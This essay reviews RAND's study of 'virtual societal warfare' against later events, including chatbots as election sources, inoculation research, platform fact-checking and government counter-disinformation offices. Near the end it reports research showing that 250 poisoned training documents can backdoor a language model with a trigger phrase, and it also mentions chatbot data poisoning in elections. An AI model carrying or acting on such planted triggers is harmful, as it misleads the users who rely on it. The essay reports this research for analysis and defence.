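Chatbots are the part of this scenario that has come closest to happening. Hendrix (2026) notes in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* that millions of people now use them to find and create election information. Xinhua reported on a survey by a political consultants' foundation in which one in five US voters planned to use AI to research a race on their ballot. Twice as many had already received election details from an AI search summary, yet only 1 percent called AI their most credible source. People seem to be accepting the summaries because they appear in search results, which is similar to the POPE.

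Campaigners have responded with a legal and fairly open form of tuning. Run for Something, a left-wing group, has a platform that tracks AI models' answers about candidates and suggests ways to change them. On the right, the Center for Campaign Innovation studies which sources the models cite. "We're campaigning for the AI vote now," its director, Eric Wilson, told *The Atlantic*. Others are less open. CETaS lists data poisoning of chatbots among the abuses it found in elections during 2025. Scala had warned of data poisoning, whereas the tuners in RAND's scenario broke into the program itself.

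Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center, a policy institute in New York, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026 and found that they consistently disputed election conspiracy theories. But most could not recognize AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made it themselves.

Official decisions in the Netherlands went wrong much as RAND feared, but without any hackers. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. One of its tools was a self-learning program that scored applications for risk and counted a lack of Dutch citizenship against the applicant. Amnesty International found in 2021 that the officials who reviewed high-scoring cases received no reason for the score. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January of that year.

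The case supports RAND's belief that an opaque program can do harm for years and discredit the institution that runs it. It gives less support to the idea that sabotaging such programs is a promising weapon. A foreign agency could disguise sabotage as an ordinary failure of this kind, but sabotage may not add much where a government already causes such failures itself.

### Where the dates were wrong

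The study's chapter on technology contains some firmer projections, mostly borrowed from market researchers and engineers. The projections for household gadgets were too optimistic. One was that Americans would be using over 55 million virtual reality headsets by 2022. Meta, the dominant maker, had sold only about 20 million Quest headsets worldwide by early 2023, according to a company presentation obtained by *The Verge*. Another was that more than half of US homes would have voice-controlled speakers by 2022. That year, a survey by National Public Media and Edison Research found that 35 percent of American adults owned one.

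By contrast, the study underestimated the speed of AI progress. Mazarr and colleagues advised readers "not to exaggerate the speed of AI advances", and thought that good video of human activity from written commands was possible within ten to 15 years, or between 2029 and 2034. OpenAI demonstrated Sora, which turned written descriptions into realistic clips of up to a minute, in February 2024, at least five years earlier than that forecast. Oddly, the Death of Reality scenario, in another chapter of the same study, has people making high-quality video this way by 2020, about four years before Sora.

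These errors change which of the attacks RAND described deserve the most attention. Tampering with virtual reality only works on people who use a headset, and far fewer people do than RAND expected. Chatbots run on the phones people already carry, and they arrived well before the study's cautious account of AI implied they would.

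## What did the report recommend, and what has become of it?

Mazarr and colleagues did not set out to write a policy agenda, but they closed their study with six suggestions for democratic governments, which they called "only a broad sketch". They warned that researchers still knew very little about manipulation, and that it might "pay to go slow" even though the problem was urgent.

RAND also suggested a modest goal, a rough balance in which no single influence dominates and people can usually identify disinformation. Democracies have never had a public debate free of falsehoods, and have worked well enough without one. RAND left open how much disruption a democracy can take.

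The suggestions follow from three expectations about the conflict:

- National security will depend on a resilient infosphere, with secure information systems, mediating institutions that people trust, and a public that recognizes manipulation.
- Governments will share the work of defense with private companies, which own most of the channels an attacker would use.
- Loose networks of hackers, activists and firms will do much of the fighting, so governments will find it harder to identify attackers, retaliate or enforce rules.

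RAND compares shared defense to public health, where carmakers and candy companies follow safety rules without thinking of themselves as health organizations. Companies have taken on some of this work. OpenAI, for example, announced the Iranian attempt to place false stories in news outlets in 2026.

The six suggestions are to fund research, inoculate the public, press social media companies to act, build new mediating institutions, work toward international norms, and study the weak points of emerging technologies.

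### Access to data

RAND wanted social media companies to "open their books" to researchers, under nondisclosure agreements if necessary. Meta's experiments during the 2020 election came close to this, but access then shrank. Twitter ended free access to its data in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking how posts spread, in August 2024. In April 2025 the US National Science Foundation said it would not support research on combating misinformation if the research could be used to infringe Americans' free speech.

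By contrast, the European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to share data with approved researchers who study risks to society.

### Correcting falsehoods

In 2010 the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that some people believed a false claim more strongly after reading a correction. This "backfire effect" suggested that fact-checking might do more harm than good. By 2019, as Mazarr and colleagues noted, other researchers had failed to reproduce the effect, and some of those behind the early work no longer thought that corrections generally backfire.

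RAND concluded that corrections work best when people have been warned beforehand and hear the correction repeatedly. A correction should also offer another explanation of events, because a denial alone leaves people without one. There was also some evidence that politicians behave better when repeating a falsehood would lose them public support.

The political scientist Emily Thorson found that even when a correction fully convinced people that an accusation was false, they could still think less of the person accused. Whoever speaks first therefore has an advantage, which is a large part of RAND's case for *inoculation*, also called prebunking.

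Later research supports this cautious view of corrections. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports that professional fact-checks and warning labels reduce belief in false stories, but often only modestly. It also found that talking to an AI reduced false beliefs but did not make people better at judging new claims.

### Does inoculation work?

An inoculation warns people that someone may try to mislead them and refutes the falsehood in advance. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a statement from the American Psychological Association, distinguishes inoculations against a particular claim from those against a technique, such as emotional manipulation. Inoculating people against techniques is more useful for countering a foreign campaign, because defenders don't know which false claims will come next.

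In experiments, inoculation has a modest effect. *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation* pools 40 studies with 85,373 participants. Soon after inoculation, people rated misleading content 0.35 standard deviations less credible, and their stated willingness to share it fell by 0.23.

These averages do not show whether people became better judges or just more suspicious, since someone who calls every story false will catch every lie. Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation* describes how Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalyzed earlier experiments in 2023, counting the true stories that people wrongly rejected. They concluded that inoculation had made people more skeptical of news in general but no better at telling true from false.

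Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, which covered 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. They found that games and videos consistently improved people's ability to tell credible from manipulative content. Two of the five authors, Sander van der Linden and Stephan Lewandowsky, are leading advocates of inoculation. *Re-examining the bad news game* reports no such improvement among Indians who played a game about producing fake news. Part of the disagreement may come from the tests, because the Indian players had to separate true headlines from false ones. That is a different skill from spotting manipulation, since a true headline can be manipulative.

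A newer American experiment is more encouraging. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) describes how researchers taught some of about 750 adults the strategies behind misinformation, which improved their judgement without making them more cynical. But 15 percent of those assigned to the lessons dropped out, mostly while reading them, compared with 8 percent of the others. People who come across such a lesson while scrolling have even less reason to finish it.

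### From the laboratory to the feed

Researchers have therefore tried showing very short videos as advertisements. In a 2022 trial on YouTube, viewers quizzed within a day of seeing one were about 5 to 10 percent better than other users at naming the technique it warned about, according to van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026), in *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*. Google has since shown such videos to hundreds of millions of people.

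Van der Linden and colleagues then showed Instagram users in Britain a 19-second video advertisement about fearmongering. In a poll afterward, 60 percent of viewers recognized emotional manipulation in a headline, compared with 38 percent of a control group. Five months later the gap was still 22 points. The advertisement cost $8.25 per thousand showings.

The result is weaker than it looks because only about 1 percent of the users invited to the poll answered it, and the researchers polled only those who had watched at least half the video. Each person judged a single headline, which was manipulative, by choosing between two answers, so a viewer who had become suspicious of everything would have got it right. The trial therefore cannot settle the dispute over whether people become better judges or just more suspicious.

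People who recognize a trick in a quiz also may not resist it elsewhere. In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) tested whether inoculation helps people notice manipulation when nobody asks them to look for it, and found little benefit.

In *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025) aimed two advertising campaigns at lists totaling 967,640 Twitter users and found no meaningful change in what users posted or shared. In the first campaign, about 0.47 percent of the links each group posted led to unreliable sites.

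This was a poor test, however. Because of Twitter's privacy rules, only about 7.5 percent of the users on the lists could have seen a video, and the researchers could not tell which ones. If the inoculation had cut unreliable links by a tenth among users who saw a video, the total for the whole group would have fallen by only 0.75 percent, or roughly 300 links out of 39,000. Ordinary variation could easily hide a drop that small.

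Nobody knows how long the protection from inoculation lasts. Roozenbeek and colleagues cite earlier research that found the same video's effect wore off within 48 hours. Faunalytics' *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer* describes a study where written inoculations still had a weak effect after about 30 days. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that the effect of their Instagram video lasted longer because a single short message is easy to remember, but they concede that the users who answered the later poll may have been more motivated. A government that relied on inoculation would probably have to keep repeating it.

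### Platforms and new referees

RAND wanted governments to give social media companies reasons to solve the problem themselves, starting with four or five steps they could take within two or three years. Facebook had already started one of these steps in December 2016, when it began working with outside fact-checkers.

In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook's parent company, Meta, announced the end of that program in the United States, saying the fact-checkers had been too politically biased and had destroyed more trust than they had created. Angie Drobnic Holan, the director of the International Fact-Checking Network, replied that fact-checkers had never removed posts, since Meta decided what to do with their findings. RAND had anticipated the argument about bias, reporting that Facebook had dropped an earlier plan to downgrade suspected fabrications after tests showed that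 the change would disproportionately affect conservative sites.

Meta adopted a version of Community Notes, a system from X in which users write corrections to one another's posts. An algorithm publishes a note only if people who usually disagree rate it as helpful. This is close to the experiments with new mediating institutions that RAND called for, because readers do not have to trust a newspaper or a panel of experts.

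Isaac Slaughter and three co-authors estimated in 2025 that reposts of a misleading post on X fell by about 46 percent once it had a note. Over the life of the post, the reduction was only about 12 percent, because most of the sharing happened before the note appeared. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas found in 2025 that X had left more than 90 percent of proposed notes unpublished. The notes also often cite professional fact-checkers, so they may get worse if Meta's decision puts fact-checkers out of business.

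A 2022 simulation by Alberto Acerbi, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier offers some support for RAND's emphasis on trusted institutions. They modeled a population's news diet and found that a small rise in people's acceptance of reliable news could do as much good as eliminating belief in misinformation, because misinformation makes up a small part of what most people read.

### Governments

Mazarr and colleagues complained that no part of the US government was clearly responsible for "infosphere security". By 2024 several offices each handled part of it, and in 2025 the Trump administration moved to close three of them.

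| Office | Its work | Decision in 2025 | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI Foreign Influence Task Force | Investigating covert foreign influence | Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded it in February | To free resources and prevent "weaponization" |
| State Department office on foreign information manipulation, successor to the Global Engagement Center | Countering foreign propaganda abroad | Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed it in April | It cost over $50 million a year and had censored Americans |
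| Foreign Malign Influence Center | Coordinating intelligence on foreign influence | Intelligence director Tulsi Gabbard announced in August that it would shrink and lose its separate role | It was redundant, and the Biden administration had used it to justify suppressing speech |

The charge of censorship was based partly on a $100,000 grant from the Global Engagement Center to the Global Disinformation Index, a British group that had listed several conservative American news sites among the riskiest for disinformation. The State Department said the money was for work abroad. James Rubin, the Global Engagement Center's last head, called the closure unilateral disarmament. Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, argued that the intelligence center existed to prevent duplication between agencies.

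RAND had warned that whoever was in power would abuse any authority to regulate facts. It noted that officials who suppressed "inaccurate" reports could have stopped the *Washington Post* from publishing its Watergate stories, which the White House called fabrications. None of the three offices had that authority. Closing them removed any staff who had overstepped, but also people who traced foreign operations, work that RAND wanted the government to get better at.

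European governments have kept more of their defenses. Scala explains that EU officials use the term "foreign information manipulation and interference" to separate coordinated deception from ordinary disagreement. They focus more on how a campaign behaves, such as whether it uses networks of fake accounts, than on whether each statement is true. This partly addresses RAND's point that skilled propagandists build misleading stories out of accurate facts.

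In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a European Democracy Shield, which includes a center for sharing expertise on such campaigns. The next month it fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The State Department then barred five Europeans from the United States, accusing them of pressing American companies to censor. One was Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the law. RAND had listed European distrust of American policy as an obstacle to international rules, and the dispute has deepened that distrust.

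### Rules between countries

According to Mazarr and colleagues, the greatest danger of virtual societal warfare may be that it slowly weakens the rule against taking territory by force, which has mostly held since 1945. If countries get used to doing each other serious harm online, they may come to respect borders less in general and eventually go back to invading one another.

Events have not followed that order. Russia seized Crimea in 2014, two years before it interfered in the US election. It invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022, although RAND had written in 2019 that large-scale invasions were mostly a thing of the past. Open attacks broke down the rule, and online manipulation seems to have done little to weaken it beforehand.

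RAND recognized that the main powers were not ready to agree on formal rules, so it asked the United States only to declare its interest in them and to fund scholarly discussion. No treaty bans virtual societal aggression. In 2015 United Nations members endorsed 11 voluntary norms for states' conduct online, including one against damaging another country's critical infrastructure. An attack on hospital software would arguably violate that norm, but a campaign of fake videos would not.

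A norm broad enough to cover everything RAND calls virtual societal warfare would be awkward for democracies, because it would face the objection that it excuses censorship. Western governments raised that objection in 2011, when Russia, China and two other countries proposed a code of conduct that would have committed states to curbing information that undermines other countries' political and social stability.

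### Protecting the software

Five of the six suggestions deal mainly with persuasion or relations between states. Only the last, to study the weaknesses of AI, virtual reality and algorithmic decisionmaking, deals directly with the sabotage that made RAND's concept new. Teaching citizens to spot fearmongering does not protect them from a corrupted loan program. Yet Mazarr and colleagues gave this last suggestion only one short paragraph.

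Others have since done much of the work. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed that 250 documents planted in a language model's training data were enough to make it produce gibberish when it met a particular phrase. Larger models needed about the same number, although they are trained on far more text. Gibberish is much easier to produce than a subtle bias in medical advice, so this does not show that the attack RAND described would work, but it suggests that data poisoning takes less effort than many people had assumed.

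The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk systems to be protected against data poisoning. These systems include programs that judge loan applicants, job candidates and students, which are almost the same examples that RAND used.

### Epistemic security and cognitive warfare

RAND starts with an attacker and considers what they could damage, whereas research on *epistemic security* starts with a society's ability to make good decisions and considers what could weaken it. Seger, Avin and colleagues developed the idea for the Alan Turing Institute in *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* (2020). They call a society epistemically secure if it can reliably protect how people produce, share and assess reliable information.

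Besides enemies, Seger and colleagues worry about "blunderers", who do harm by mistake, about closed communities, and about an abundance of information that leaves people little attention for what matters. *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* warns against addressing these threats separately, because a fix for one can worsen another. It recommends mapping the whole system and having experts play the adversary.

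The difference matters when false information spreads with no clear attacker behind it. In *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security*, Seger (2026) describes the riots after a 2024 stabbing in Southport, England. Officials were slow to release information about the suspect, and invented stories about the suspect's identity spread in its absence. An analyst using RAND's concept would look for foreign involvement, while one using Seger's would start with the officials' delay.

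The two approaches have since moved closer. In September 2025 the think tank Demos and CETaS brought together 30 experts to work through four imagined crises. In one, hostile states spend months spreading doubts about British banks. When small but real thefts from accounts come to light, people take them as proof of a cover-up and rush to withdraw their money. This combination of slow persuasion and real intrusion is what RAND called virtual societal warfare. Seger cites a precedent for part of the scenario from 2019, when false rumors on WhatsApp led customers to withdraw money from Metro Bank, which was solvent.

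*Cognitive warfare*, a term used within NATO, is closer to RAND's term because it also assumes an adversary. It focuses on how people think and react, so it covers propaganda better than database tampering. Van Diggelen, Aidman and colleagues (2025), writing for NATO's science organization, consider how AI might help defenders find and counter hostile campaigns. They point out that defenders can harm free expression more visibly than attackers do, because people feel censored when a platform removes their posts.

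RAND's own term has not spread as far as either of these. Democracy Digest used it in the headline "'Tsunami Democràtic': Emerging risk of virtual societal warfare," which names a Catalan protest movement. In 2021 a research group at the National Autonomous University of Mexico posted a Spanish summary of the study by Mazarr and colleagues. These notices show that people read the study, but they don't show that any government acted on it. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) discusses many of the same dangers and cites Seger's report and Herbert Lin, but not RAND.

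Mazarr's later work focused more on domestic conditions. *The Societal Foundations of National Competitiveness*, which RAND published in 2022, examines the qualities that make countries succeed in long rivalries, such as shared opportunity, effective institutions and a common identity. Other RAND researchers continued to study manipulation, and in 2023 William Marcellino and colleagues warned that generative AI would let China and others run large numbers of convincing fake accounts.

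### Is it a war?

Some critics think that talk of war makes foreign manipulation sound more powerful than it is. Kallberg, Burk and Thuraisingham doubted in *COVID-19* (2020) that Russia had gained much from its investment in information warfare. Kallberg worked at the US Military Academy, so the doubt is not confined to civilians. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in 2023 that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown. They reasoned that false stories were already plentiful and most people were not looking for them, so making more would not create an audience.

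The other worry is that governments that believe they are at war may treat domestic critics as enemy agents and ordinary argument as an attack. Buzzell (2023), in a philosophy dissertation, called for a separate "ethics of cognitive security" to examine how democratic states use their power against information threats.

Mazarr and colleagues anticipated much of this. They put domestic problems first and spend more space on the dangers of regulating speech than on any proposal to restrict it. But readers who know only the title will miss this. An official seeking money or powers will find the word "warfare" more useful than the report's qualifications, and RAND chose that word even though most of its suggestions resemble public health, education and software maintenance.
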